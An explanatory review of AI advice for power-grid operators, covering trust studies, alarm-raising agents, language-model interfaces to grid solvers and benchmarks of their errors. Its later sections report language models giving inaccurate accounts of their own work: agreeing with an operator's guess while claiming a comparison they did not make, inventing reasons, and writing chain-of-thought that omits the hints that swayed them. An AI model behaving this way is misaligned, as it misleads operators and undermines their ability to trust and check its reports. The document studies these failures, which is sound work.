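*A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022) compares the performance of only one participant with and without AI advice. Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, had him resolve seven simulated emergencies on a 118-bus grid in a replica control room. He resolved each one both with and without ACAT, an early prototype that uses a neural network to recommend actions as text.

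The participant took longer with ACAT in four of the seven scenarios, although the overall difference was not statistically significant. In five scenarios he trusted ACAT less than the written operating procedures on every measure, by about one point on a five-point scale. His lower trust was reasonable, because ACAT often recommended load shedding, while he solved every scenario without shedding load. ACAT also identified places by bus number, but operators know substations by name. He said that interpreting the advice took longer than carrying out a solution without it.

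Some results were more favourable to ACAT. In a simulated loss of a 345-kilovolt line, the participant worked with ACAT on the first day and without it on the next. The study scored how much he changed the grid to solve the problem, with lower scores better. He scored 491 with ACAT and 568 without it, but took 630 seconds with ACAT and 417 without. Wenskovitch and colleagues conclude that ACAT helped him in this scenario even though he did not trust it. With one person and one run in each condition, the difference could easily be due to chance.

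The participant also made a mistake of his own in another scenario. He found a complete solution in the study software but left out a step at the simulated control console because he was confident that a single action would be enough, so some equipment stayed outside its limits.

Wenskovitch and colleagues suggest that more transparency may not be enough to build trust. Building trust would also be the wrong goal for a tool like ACAT, because a good explanation should help the operator reject an unnecessary load-shedding recommendation sooner.

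### Liking an explanation and catching bad advice

Operators can like an explanation that does not improve their accuracy. *XAI for Anomaly Analysis by Power Plant Operators* describes a dashboard that Dix, Koltermann and colleagues built at the Boxberg coal-fired power plant in Germany. It detects abnormal conditions and explains them in several ways. In 2023 the team interviewed five operators for about 15 minutes each and asked them to rate the dashboard's elements from 0 to 4.

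All five operators gave the top rating to a chart of how much each sensor signal contributed to the anomaly. Operators said it would show them where to send a colleague to look for the fault. Most also gave the top rating to a comparison of each signal's actual and expected course, which their present screens do not show directly. They agreed that the AI should only alert them, never intervene. The interviews did not test whether the chart helped operators tell a real fault from a false alarm, the dashboard's main purpose.

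*Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control* (Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger experiment, in which 11 professionals and 10 students used software that proposes how to keep aircraft apart. When a heatmap explained the proposals, participants had a lower mental workload, measured from brain activity, and were more willing to use the software. But both results could also occur if people checked the advice less.

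In another experiment outside the energy sector, explanations changed decisions without improving them. McCombs School of Business' *When Should Humans Override AI?* reports that participants were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override a recommendation when its explanation highlighted gender instead of factors relevant to the task. They suspected bias, but these overrides were no more accurate than the others. The size of the effect may differ for grid operators, who have more expertise and different suspicions. But an operator might similarly reject a sound plan because its explanation highlights a meter that seems irrelevant.

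How often operators accept AI advice is a poor measure of success. For example, suppose a controller makes 100 recommendations, 90 of them good, and that when operators reject one, their own plan works 80% of the time.

| | Without explanations | With persuasive explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Good recommendations accepted (of 90) | 81 | 89 |
| Bad recommendations rejected (of 10) | 3 | 1 |
| Operator's own plans that work | 9.6 | 1.6 |
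| Good outcomes (of 100) | 90.6 | 90.6 |

The explanations raise acceptance from 88% to 98% and save the operator a lot of work, so a survey would probably show high satisfaction. But the number of good outcomes stays the same, and the operator carries out nine bad recommendations instead of seven. If those bad recommendations cause blackouts, the explanations have made the grid less safe. Studies therefore need to count accepted good and bad recommendations separately.

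### Choices in the design of an assistant

Cassiadoro and colleagues draw on decades of control-room experience to list six conditions a new tool must meet for operators to accept it. It must address a real problem, be accurate, resolve the problem efficiently and without ambiguity, give a clear message, be maintainable enough to run around the clock, and let people take manual control. The list does not require the tool to explain how it reached its answer, though they do ask for transparency in tools that calculate risk. The list is expert opinion, but it fits ACAT's problems well, since ACAT's advice was not accurate or clear enough.

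An advisory tool can show operators several options instead of a single recommendation. GridOptions presents evidence for and against each of its strategies, so operators have to compare them instead of just accepting or rejecting one. Its designers expect this to reduce both over-reliance and under-reliance. That is reasonable but untested, because the TenneT study didn't compare the tool with a version that gives a single recommendation.

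AI tools can also show operators the predicted consequences of their advice. In TenneT's recordings, operators first compared the strategies in an overview table, then opened a detailed table to see which lines each strategy would load and by how much. They sometimes skipped the last view, a drawing of the switching actions, because they already knew the actions. This suggests that experienced operators need to see a plan's effects more than its steps. ACAT's advice to shed load, by contrast, came without information that an operator would need, such as reactive power output.

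A system can also give explanations only when the operator asks for them. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025) describes a workflow in which the dispatcher sees a recommendation with its predicted effect and the model's confidence. The dispatcher can then accept it, ask for an explanation, or look for another action by hand or with the help of a second agent. Cartocci and colleagues cite earlier research that supports this arrangement. In that research, air traffic controllers valued explanations most when they disagreed with the advice or had to document a decision. When the advice matched their expectations, explanations were often unnecessary and could overload them. However, people affected by automation bias are the least likely to ask for an explanation.

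Asking for the operator's own judgement first is a more direct remedy. Marot and colleagues list anchoring, the tendency to rely too much on the first piece of information, among the biases that an assistant should counteract. If the operator has to name the line at risk and a possible remedy before the recommendation appears, the recommendation cannot be the anchor. The operator also keeps practising, which may slow the loss of skill. This takes time, so the method suits planning for the next day better than an overload that leaves ten minutes to act.

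Operators using GridOptions form their own view of the problem, but not of the solution, before they see the tool's advice. They look at the forecast with no remedy applied, find the congested hours and decide that action is necessary, then add the proposed strategies to the screen. None of the operator studies compared this order with one in which the advice comes first.

Conversation between operator and assistant is less developed. Viebahn, Niforatos and Koster write in *Designing for human-AI teaming in power system control room decision support* that the tools now in control rooms offer only one-way assistance. Their own work on two-way collaboration is at the design stage.

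### Agents that call for help

An operator cannot watch every decision an autonomous controller makes, so the 2021 L2RPN competition rewarded agents for raising an alarm before they failed. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2022) describes the rules and results. The competition took place entirely in simulation, on 24 one-week scenarios.

The attention budget that limited these alarms held at most 3 points. Each alarm cost one point, and the budget recovered by 1.5 points a day. If the grid failed, an alarm was valid only if the agent had raised it between 10 and 60 minutes earlier. A later alarm would leave a person no time to study the problem, and an earlier one would be too vague. An agent received 100 points for a scenario without failure and −200 for a failure without a valid alarm. The scores for valid alarms fit the formula

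100 × [1 − ((T − 35) / 25)²] × F

where T is the number of minutes between alarm and failure, and F is 1 if the alarm named the right one of three areas and about 2/3 if it did not. (Marot and colleagues give a version without the square, but it does not match their results.) An alarm 45 minutes ahead that names the wrong area scores 100 × 0.84 × 2/3 = 56. These points made up 30% of the final score, and the cost of running the grid determined the rest.

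The winner and the runner-up each kept the grid running in 16 of the 24 scenarios. The winner gave the simulated operator a valid alarm at roughly the right time before five of its eight failures, and the runner-up did so before four of its eight. By the formula, only one of these nine alarms identified the right area, while random guesses would average three.

The winner raised fewer alarms, 0.63 a day compared with 0.78. It searched up to four steps ahead for actions that would relieve an overload, and raised an alarm only if it found none. The runner-up was quicker to react to any overload and spent 10% of the time with too little budget for another alarm, compared with 1.5% for the winner. Most of the failures without a valid alarm came soon after the simulated opponent disconnected a high-voltage line.

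A further experiment showed that it is harder to add useful alarms to better controllers. Marot and colleagues wrote a simple rule that raises an alarm when one line is out and another is overloaded. They attached it to a passive agent, which does nothing, and to an expert agent, which simulates many actions. Both agents failed in all 24 test scenarios. The rule gave a valid alarm for 14 of the passive agent's failures but only 10 of the expert agent's. The expert agent could solve many of the overloads that triggered the rule, so those alarms wasted its budget, and its remaining failures had more complicated causes. When the team added simulations of possible line outages, the number of valid alarms rose to 21 for the passive agent and 13 for the expert agent.

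An agent's own confidence scores may also be a poor trigger for alarms. PNNL's *An Electric Grid That Thinks Ahead* (2024) reports that researchers asked human experts to rate their confidence in a model trained on data from the eastern North American grid. On average, the experts' ratings predicted model behaviour that the model's own confidence scores missed. The article does not give the number of experts.

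No person received the competition's alarms, and the alarms did not affect the simulated grid, so the results do not show whether an operator could have taken over in time. But an operator who learned to relax whenever the alarm was silent would have had no useful warning of three of the winner's eight failures.

### An experiment that would settle the question

A conclusive test would put licensed operators in a realistic simulator. Some would work without advice, some with AI recommendations alone, and some with recommendations plus one type of explanation, such as attribution scores or simulated consequences. Another group would record their own judgement before seeing the recommendations. A known share of the recommendations would be bad, for example because the grid model still includes a line that has tripped. The test would mainly measure the share of bad recommendations that operators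 reject, the share of good ones they accept, the time they take and the state of the grid afterwards. Testing the operators without AI advice some months later would show any loss of skill.

It is hard to find enough operators to test whether explanations help them catch bad recommendations. Suppose operators catch half of the bad recommendations without explanations and 70% with them. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, a study needs about 90 bad recommendations in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting this difference. If only one recommendation in ten is bad, TenneT's eight operators would each have to judge more than 110 recommendations per condition. They would actually need to judge more than this, because repeated decisions by the same person are not independent.

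Several grid companies would therefore have to pool their operators. Much of the software already exists. AI4REALNET (2026) presents a platform that combines the Grid2Op simulator with an operator interface, RL agents and an alarm function.

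## How language models are connected to grid tools, and what they gain

An operator who doubts a recommended plan can test an alternative by setting up a study in separate software. A language-model interface would let the operator type the question into a chat instead. A large language model, a neural network trained to predict text, turns the request into calls to grid software and reports the results.

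In most designs, the language model does not compute power flows itself. Rojas, Albassam and colleagues explain in *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) that text prediction does not enforce the laws of physics, and that a model's wrong flow values read as fluently as its right ones. They propose that an interface show a number only if a trusted solver produced it and it passed a check against physical and operating limits.

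### From question to answer

Take the three-bus grid from the earlier example, after the controller has moved 30 megawatts of generation from bus 1 to bus 2. An operator asks which single line outage would overload another line. The interface handles the request in five steps:

1. The interface sends the language model the question, the conversation so far and a list of tools, with each tool's name, purpose and arguments.
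2. The model replies with a structured request to run one of the tools. In the prototype that Jin, Kim and Kwon (2025) describe in *GridMind*, the tool for this job has the name `run_n1_contingency_analysis`. The model fills in arguments such as the grid and the lines to test.
3. Ordinary software checks the format of the request and starts the power-flow solver, which removes each line in turn and computes the remaining flows.
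4. The solver returns its results. Losing line 1-2 raises the loading of line 1-3 to 1.2, and losing line 2-3 raises it to 1.8. Losing line 1-3 overloads nothing.
5. The model calls another tool if it needs more data. Otherwise it writes the answer: losing either line 1-2 or line 2-3 would overload line 1-3.

The solver supplies every number, but the answer still depends on how the model interprets the question. "Overload" can refer to a line's normal limit or to the higher limit that operators accept for a short time after a fault. *Grid-Mind* (Shamseldein, 2026), a separate system from GridMind, allows 100% of the thermal limit in normal operation and 110% after an outage. A line at 105% after an outage would therefore be overloaded only under the normal limit. The model may also have to determine whether the operator means the present grid or this evening's forecast. A useful answer includes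 the limit and the grid state used.

GridMind makes such answers easier to check by storing the latest solution, the solver's output and a log of every change to the grid model. Each number in an answer corresponds to a field in the solver's output. Before the language model reports a result, the software confirms that the solver reached a solution and that power in and power out match within a small tolerance.

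### Retrieval of procedures and alarms

To answer some questions, a language model needs documents rather than a calculation. In retrieval, software searches a collection of texts for passages related to the question and adds them to the model's input. The collection might include operating procedures, reports of past incidents or alarms from the last hour.

The best-known project for control rooms is eGridGPT, from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory. *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) describes a platform that combines a language model with a digital twin (a simulated copy of the grid) and displays that change according to the question. More recent slides by Kroposki, *Generative AI for Grid Operations*, add an alarm tool. In the slides' example, an operator asks the tool to check the alarms and run simulations. The tool reports that many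 substations have stopped sending measurements and offers to restart the data link. It also warns of overloaded lines and falling frequency, and points to the relevant emergency procedure. Kroposki gives no test grid, number of tasks or success rate, so the example shows the intended use but not how well the tool works.

Wen and Chen (2025) tested retrieval in *X-GridAgent* as one part of a larger system. They loaded ERCOT's operating guides and asked for the maximum delay of certain relays that disconnect customers when frequency falls. The system returned 20 cycles, a third of a second at 60 hertz, and cited the section and paragraph, so an operator can check the answer against the guide.

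Tables of grid data are harder to search than documents. On a synthetic Texas grid with 2,000 buses, the solver's table of line results has 3,992 rows. Ordinary retrieval cuts such a table into blocks of text and may miss the most heavily loaded lines. X-GridAgent has the language model choose the relevant table and columns, then sorts the rows by loading before searching them.

### Tool calling to solvers

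Most recent research systems rely on tool calling, as in the outage example. *Beyond Black Boxes* (2026), a presentation on the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's website, argues that AI should run existing planning tools rather than replace their solvers, because the power sector will not accept black-box solutions for tasks such as clearing the market.

X-GridAgent splits a request into tasks and sends each to a group of tools. When a user asks it to find the five most heavily loaded lines on a 118-bus grid and test the loss of each, it runs a power flow, retrieves the five lines and simulates five outages. Wen and Chen tested it with 11 requests on standard grids of 39 to 300 buses and on the Texas grid, using OpenAI's GPT-5. They ran each request 30 times, and every answer was correct. The repetitions show that the system is consistent, but 11 requests are too few to show how it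 would handle the variety of questions in a control room.

Jin and colleagues tested GridMind with six models, five from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. All six succeeded every time at finding the cheapest dispatch on the 118-bus grid. They then had to name the five most critical line outages, a task with no reference answer. Five models chose the same lines and reported a maximum overload of 137%. GPT-5 Mini differed on one line and reported 165%. The answers took 25 to 93 seconds.

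X-GridAgent uses the same solver package as GridMind and was also tested on the 118-bus grid. If both systems number the lines the same way, three of the five outages on GridMind's majority list (lines 6, 7 and 171) caused low voltage but no overloads in X-GridAgent's results. The 137% figure may come from one of the other two outages, or the systems may have used different dispatches or line limits. Users can't tell which explanation is right from the answers alone.

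*PowerChain* (Badmus, Sang and colleagues, 2025) tested a language model on real data from a utility, Vermont Electric Cooperative. The data described feeders, the lines that carry power from a substation to customers. The researchers wrote 40 tasks, such as working out how much solar power a feeder can accept, and had experts solve each one with a sequence of tool calls. They gave the model ten of the solved tasks as examples and tested it on the other 30. A run passed if it reached the same numerical result as the experts. The table shows the average share of passes over five runs per task.

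| What the model received | GPT-5, all tasks | GPT-5, hard tasks | GPT-4o mini, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool names and arguments | 38% | 10% | 27% |
| Descriptions of the tools as well | 81% | 62% | 39% |
| Descriptions and passages from research papers | 71% | 40% | 39% |
| Descriptions and ten solved examples | 93% | 80% | 55% |

Solved examples helped both models, but passages from the papers behind the tools made GPT-5 perform worse. The papers explain the methods but not the order in which to call the tools. A utility building such an interface may therefore gain more from recording how its engineers carry out studies than from giving the model its manuals.

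*PowerDAG* (Badmus and Pandey, 2026) presents the successor system, which adds a supervisor. The supervisor is ordinary software that checks whether the necessary earlier steps have run before it allows a tool call. Suppose an operator asks for the flows with line 1-2 open, and the language model calls the solver without first updating the grid model. Without the supervisor, the solver would finish normally and return the flows with the line still closed, with no sign of an error. The supervisor blocks the call and reports the missing step to the language model. It intervened at least once in 78.8% of the system's runs.

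Badmus and Pandey tested PowerDAG on 150 new tasks for four Vermont feeders, with 108 tools and ten language models. It completed 98.0% of tasks with GPT-5.5, which is no longer the newest model, and 97.3% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. It completed 73.3% with the much older GPT-4o mini and 12.7% with Llama 3.2-3B, which is small enough to run on a laptop. Because the same design can perform very well or very poorly depending on the model, scores from 2024 and 2025 do not show what the models of late 2026 can do.

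The high scores apply to familiar kinds of work, because the new tasks belong to the same ten families as the solved examples. The test compares the model's tool calls with an expert's but does not grade the written answer. *PFAgent* (She, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes evaluating the quality of explanations alongside task success and numerical consistency, which would cover this gap.

Language models are now commonly used in studies for connecting new power stations and large consumers to the grid. With the model DeepSeek-V3, Shamseldein's system chose the right tool in 84% of 50 scenarios on the 118-bus grid and extracted the details of every request correctly. In November 2026, the company Grid Agents published a much larger test, with 519 power-system tasks. Huang, Kapoor and Louise (2026) report in *An Agentic Framework for Automated Power System Studies and Grid Connection Assessment*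 that the company's own product was the most accurate and the fastest of the systems compared.

### Teams of agents that propose actions

The systems described so far mostly answer questions about the grid. *Grid-Agent* (Zhang, Saber and colleagues, 2025) also decides how to fix problems, which makes it a controller. It divides the work among five programs. The first lists violations, such as overloaded lines, low voltages and disconnected buses. A language model then plans a series of actions, with instructions to try switching first, batteries second and load shedding last. An executor applies the plan to a copy of the grid model, and a validator solves the power flow again. If the plan hasn't improved the results, the validator restores the copy and requests another plan. The last program writes a summary for people.

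The team tested Grid-Agent on a 30-bus transmission grid, a European medium-voltage grid with about 15 buses and a 69-bus distribution grid. The seven scenarios included one with 29 simultaneous violations. GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash resolved every scenario. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite managed 63%, and GPT-4.1 nano 44%. Gemini 2.5 Flash took less than six seconds on average.

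Part of this success may come from letting Grid-Agent place a limited number of batteries at buses of its choice, whereas a control room can only use batteries already installed. The team leaves a comparison with conventional optimisation to future work, so the results do not show whether the plans cost more or cut off more load than necessary.

Rojas and colleagues built a similar system, GridDebugAgent, to repair grid states that violate limits after an outage. It did less well, fully repairing 17 of 39 cases and reducing the total number of violations by 52.3%. The tests differ too much to rank the two systems, but the result suggests that perfect scores on a few scenarios may not carry over to other outages.

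The validator's before-and-after comparison is the most useful part of Grid-Agent's explanation for an operator, because a solver produced it. The written summary gives reasons for the plan, but a language model can write plausible reasons that didn't affect its choice.

### Models trained on dispatch data

*GAIA* (Cheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) trains a language model to produce dispatch answers itself instead of calling tools. The team trained Meta's Llama 2 on 160,000 examples. About 85% came from simulations of grids with 14 to 118 buses, which the team turned into questions and answers about adjusting generators, judging whether the grid is safe and choosing the order in which to restart it after a blackout. The rest came from textbooks, papers and industry rules.

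The team tested GAIA on ElecBench, a set of questions on power dispatch, and used GPT-4 to score the answers. The table shows the factual accuracy scores, apparently out of 10, for the largest version of GAIA and the models it was compared with.

| Model | Dispatch | Monitoring | Restart after a blackout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | 5.56 | 6.88 | 6.10 |
| GAIA, 70 billion parameters | 5.86 | 7.70 | 8.31 |
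| GPT-4 | 7.42 | 8.33 | 8.39 |

Training helped most with restarting the grid and hardly at all with dispatch, the task in GAIA's title. GPT-4, which had no special training for grids, scored higher on all three tasks. But GPT-4 also graded its own answers and had helped write GAIA's training data, so its scores are not independent. ElecBench scores are ratings of answers, so they can't be compared with the success rates of PowerDAG or Grid-Agent.

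A trained model is also hard to keep current. If a company builds a new line, a solver needs only an updated grid model, while a language model trained on the old grid may need retraining. Specialised training can still be useful. *Testing Fine Tuned Large Language Models for Power System Analysis* (2026) combines a trained model with retrieval and runs both entirely offline, to reduce the risk that an attacker misuses the model's tools.

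### Evidence for the claimed benefits

Developers claim many benefits for operators and engineers, but most tests measure whether the software completes a task, not whether a person works better with it.

| Claimed benefit | Best available evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer screens to search | An aim of eGridGPT, according to Kroposki | Argued |
| Access for people who do not program | Systems carry out requests in plain English, but researchers wrote the requests | Argued |
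| Faster studies | Answers within seconds or minutes on test grids | Simulated; total working time not measured |
| Alarm summaries | Shenzhen's dispatch model filters out most of the signals a dispatcher would otherwise see | Reported from real use; missed alarms not reported |
| Shift reports | Grid-Agent summarises its own solutions, but has no shift-report test | Argued |
| Questions to a controller about its action | Short texts for a simulated voltage controller and answers about a toy game | Simulated |

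Faster studies are the most plausible benefit. *Grid-Orch* (2026), which describes a system for distribution grids, reports that an analysis that takes several hours manually takes less than two minutes with the system. But an engineer signing off on the study also has to check that the model chose the right feeder, limits and season. If that takes an hour, the engineer still saves time, but much less than the computing times suggest. The half-hour saving per plan reported from Hangzhou is a shift leader's estimate, not a timed comparison.

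For explainability, the most important questions are about why a controller acted, and most of these interfaces lack the tools to answer them. Suppose an operator asks why a neural controller split substation 4. An interface with only a power-flow solver can calculate what the split does to line 9, but it cannot access the controller's reasons. To answer, it would have to retrieve the state the controller received, the threshold that triggered it, the alternatives it simulated and perhaps attribution scores for its network. The language model could then put this material into words, but its answer could be no more faithful than the underlying records and scores.

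*EnergyX* provides a plain-language interface for energy forecasting and anomaly detection. It runs the requested forecast and bases its explanation on SHAP scores, counterfactuals and statistical tests. Nobody seems to have built a similar interface for a learned controller on a transmission grid.

### Pilots at grid companies and access to controls

Grid companies have begun to use systems of this general kind, most visibly in China. In Hangzhou and Xiong'an, people still issue or confirm the orders. Shenzhen's model is involved in automatic restoration, but the extent of its role is unclear.

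In the United States, the work is closer to research. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reports that the Department of Energy is funding tools to support operators in real time. A guest speaker at ERCOT in December 2025 remarked in *A Roadmap toward Agentic Intelligence in Power Systems* that industry typically lags behind academics. The gap is narrower in planning, where mistakes can be caught before they affect the grid. For example, *Skill-Based AI Agents for Power-System Studies* (2026) connects language models to PSS/E, a commercial simulation package from Siemens.

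Security rules also limit which models a control room can use. Kroposki states that North American standards for protecting critical infrastructure currently prohibit cloud services in control rooms, which would exclude GPT-5.5 and most of the other models with the best scores. Companies can instead run open-weight models on their own computers. With one of these, Qwen3.6-27B, PowerDAG completed 92.7% of its tasks on a server with two high-end graphics processors, about five percentage points below the best cloud model. Control rooms could therefore still have a capable interface without cloud services.

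None of the research systems described here has issued a control action on a live grid. GridMind can change the demand at a bus only in its grid model, and Grid-Agent operates switches only in a simulated copy of the grid. The alarm tool in Kroposki's slides comes closer, because it asks the operator whether to redispatch generation, yes or no. The slides do not show whether a "yes" would send a command to power stations or only start a study.

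The chat window looks the same whether a language model can only run grid studies or can also control equipment, so a company that wants to know whether its assistant could open a breaker has to inspect the assistant's tools and their access rights. A model that can call only study software cannot operate the grid, however an operator words the request. Once someone adds a tool that writes to the control system, the model could misunderstand a request and switch a real line unless an approval step stops it.

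## Wrong numbers and invented reasons in language-model answers

A language-model interface can mislead an operator even when it has no access to any controls. Three kinds of error can all occur on the three-bus grid from the earlier example, after a controller has moved 30 megawatts of generation from bus 1 to bus 2:

- **An invented fact.** An operator asks how heavily loaded line 1-3 would be if line 1-2 failed. The language model answers 0.9 without calling the solver. The correct loading is 1.2.
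- **An invented reason for its own answer.** The operator suspects that losing line 2-3 would be the worst outage and asks for confirmation. The model confirms it and adds that it compared all three outages. The fact is right, but the model only went along with the suggestion, and would have done the same if the suggestion had been wrong.
- **An invented account of another controller.** The operator asks why the neural controller moved the generation. The model answers that the controller wanted to relieve line 1-3. In reality, the controller makes the same shift every weekday evening, whatever the flows, but the language model cannot see into it.

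A power-flow solver would catch only the invented fact. The other two answers would pass, because losing line 2-3 is the worst outage and the shift does relieve line 1-3.

### How often models get grid facts wrong

*PS-HalluBench* (Chowdhury, Rahman and Li, 2026) tested ten language models on 200 hand-written questions about model grids. The language models had no solver, code or document search. On average they answered 39% of the questions correctly, and the best, GPT-5.4, answered 73.5% correctly.

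| Type of question (40 each) | All ten models | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations and optimal decisions | 31.0% | 60.0% |
| Which elements connect to which | 30.0% | 70.0% |
| Which operating limits the grid violates | 21.8% | 62.5% |
| Whether a premise in the question is true | 55.3% | 87.5% |
| Whether the data are sufficient for an answer | 58.8% | 87.5% |

Models did worst on questions about operating limits, which operators ask often. An answer counted as wrong if it missed a violation, reported one that did not exist or named the wrong component.

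Errors also grow with grid size. Rojas and colleagues asked three models to work out the full state of standard test grids from the grid data alone, then let the same models call a solver. They varied demand and generation 40 times per grid so that the models could not recall published solutions. The table shows the average error in the power flow on a line, in megawatts.

| Test grid | Claude Opus 4.7 alone | GPT-5.4 alone | GPT-5.5 alone | Each model with a solver |
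|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 buses | 5.2 | 2.3 | 3.1 | under 0.01 |
| 30 buses | 10.9 | 7.3 | 6.4 | under 0.01 |
| 57 buses | 31.1 | 31.8 | 40.6 | under 0.01 |
| 118 buses | 67.8 | 53.7 | 98.8 | under 0.01 |

An operator who checked only the voltages might not notice anything wrong. On the 118-bus grid, GPT-5.5's voltages were off by an average of only 0.7% of the nominal value, partly because voltages on a healthy grid stay close to nominal. But its power flows were physically impossible, with power in and power out differing by an average of 83 megawatts per bus.

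Newer models still need a solver. In the test by Huang and colleagues, which compared their company's own product with others, GPT-6.1 sol answered 48% of the 519 tasks correctly without tools. Its combined score for correct answers and verified work was 40.8% alone and 99.4% inside Codex CLI, a coding agent that can run its own calculations. When Chowdhury and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 verified data on grid connections, its score on questions about those connections rose from 70% to 97.5%.

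### What a solver cannot correct

A solver's number can be correct but irrelevant to the question, for example if it was computed for this morning's grid instead of this evening's forecast. Huang and colleagues therefore replay each system's tool calls and give full credit only if the required study ran on the required grid state. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026) also avoids grading prose by requiring structured solutions for its 41 families of tasks. A program recomputes the engineering quantities and lists any limits that a solution violates.

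A list of correct numbers can also be incomplete. In *PowerAgentBench-SS*, Mylonas, Foti and colleagues (2026) use the term "false-safe" for a claim that a dangerous state is secure when no valid calculation supports it. They asked language models to find the 20 most severe double outages on a 39-bus grid. Each model could simulate only 80 of the 1,035 possible pairs of lines.

GPT-5.5 used all 80 simulations and reported only pairs it had simulated, so every entry on its list had evidence behind it. But on average it found only 30% of the 20 worst pairs, so an operator who took its list as complete would overlook 14 of them. A simple rule that starts with the most heavily loaded lines found 52%, and GPT-5.5 had a tool that ranked pairs this way. The test used a simplified power-flow model without voltages, and GPT-5.5's results varied widely between operating conditions.

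The same problem affects recommendations. Chowdhury and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to choose the best sites for small generators on simulated feeders. It found the best option in 20% of cases on its own and in 70% when it could test ten options with a solver, two at a time. In the other 30%, the solver correctly evaluated every option the model proposed, but the model had not proposed the best one. A simple rule using the same solver found the best option in 55% of cases and took a fraction of a second, compared with more than seven minutes for GPT-5.4.

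Adding tools does not guarantee good control either. *Toward An Explainable Electric Power Grid Operation Assistant Using Large Language Models* (Ravichandran, 2025), a master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, describes building plain and tool-assisted agents and testing them in the L2RPN environment. The agents did better in scenarios that required them to explore different actions, but struggled in steady-state operation. Ravichandran attributes part of the difficulty to how the agents were connected to the tools and the simulator. Limited computing power also restricted the choice of model and scenario length, so the thesis is weak evidence about what the models of late 2026 could do.

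Developers can take some of these choices away from the language model. Shamseldein's system always sends questions about grid capacity to the appropriate tool, so the model cannot answer them from memory. This works only for types of question that the developers anticipated.

Software can also compare the finished answer with the solver's output. Rojas and colleagues define the faithfulness of an answer with K numbers as

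Faith = (1/K) × (how many of the K numbers match the solver's values within a tolerance)

The suggested tolerances are 1% for line flows and one cent for costs. The measure catches a misread or invented value but not an omission. If the solver finds three overloaded lines and the answer correctly reports only two of them, the score is still a perfect 1.

### Cited sources and refusals

A language model can base answers about rules, procedures and equipment history on cited documents, much as it can base calculated answers on a solver's output, but a citation helps only if it points to the right passage. Huang and colleagues asked 45 questions about British grid regulation. Their own system and the coding agent Claude Code both answered all of them correctly, but Claude Code found only 86% of the relevant evidence. On questions that asked for a number from a single passage, it found 63%. An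 engineer who looked up one of the wrong citations would not find the number there and would have to search for it.

A language model can also quote a standard accurately when that standard doesn't apply. Meng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Supervised Artificial Intelligence Researchers in Electric Power Systems*, warn that a retrieved standard may be out of date or written for another region or voltage level. The citation would look correct to anyone who checked only the wording.

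Even with the right evidence, a model may draw the wrong conclusion. *PowerBench* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models with 300 questions about two years of synthetic readings and reports for 761 pieces of grid equipment. The best model, GPT-5.6-Sol, averaged 74.2% across three types of task. In one type, models had to read an inspection report and work out from later measurements how the equipment's condition had changed. DeepSeek-V4-Pro retrieved 96% of the evidence for this task but answered half of the questions correctly. On questions comparing several pieces of equipment, Kimi-K3 retrieved 68% of the evidence and answered 2.7% correctly. Listing the retrieved sources under a wrong answer would make it look better supported than it was.

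When essential data are missing, the model should decline to answer. One of Chowdhury and colleagues' questions gives the voltage magnitudes at the two ends of a lossless line, 1.00 and 1.01, and asks which way active power flows. The magnitudes alone are not enough to answer it, because the direction depends on the voltage angles. Across all ten models, only 41% of responses to such questions were correct, compared with 78% for answerable ones. The researchers had not told the models that they could decline, so clear instructions might improve the result.

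On all 40 questions about whether the data were sufficient, the ten models' scores ranged from 32.5% to 87.5%. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often a model guesses instead of declining when it cannot answer a factual question correctly. A model that always declined would have a rate of zero, however little it knew. The measure is also not specific to grids, so a company should test how a model handles missing grid data before choosing it for a control room.

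A model can also decline too often, which makes it useless in an emergency and may lead an operator to stop asking it. Ordinary software can enforce some refusals, for example by blocking an answer when the solver fails to reach a solution or a measurement is out of date. It is much harder to write a rule that identifies which data a new question requires, as in the voltage-angle example. Huang and colleagues' system is designed to answer only from evidence, but it still failed to decline six of 51 questions about company reports that the reports could not answer.

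### Why stated reasons can be false

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. These steps often improve the answer, but they can leave out things that affected it, even though they look like a record of how the model reached it. The model produces each word through a large internal computation, and the written steps may describe only part of that computation.

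*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers traced the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The model reached the correct sum by combining an estimate of its rough size with other stored patterns. When asked how it had found the answer, it described the method children learn at school, adding the digits and carrying the one, which it had not used.

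Researchers use hints to measure how often a model's written reasoning leaves out something that influenced its answer. They ask a question, then ask it again with a suggested answer in the text. If the model switches to the suggested answer, the hint probably caused the change. The researchers then check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint. In tests from 2025 that Barez and colleagues review, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's about 39%.

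Later results vary more. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested 12 open-weight models and found rates between 39.7% and 89.9%, with no strong link to model size. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8%, almost twice the earlier figure. The study attributes the gap to different hints, model versions and methods of judging the reasoning. Barez and colleagues cite a warning that hint tests can overstate the problem. A single percentage therefore cannot describe how honest a model's reasoning is in general.

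*Lie to Me* also found that models were least likely to acknowledge hints that put social pressure on them, such as a user's stated opinion. An operator who includes a guess in the question applies the same kind of pressure. The models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their reasoning texts but in only about 28.6% of their final answers. If the interface displays only the final answer, the operator will usually miss the mention of the hint, so the audit trail should keep the reasoning text where it is available.

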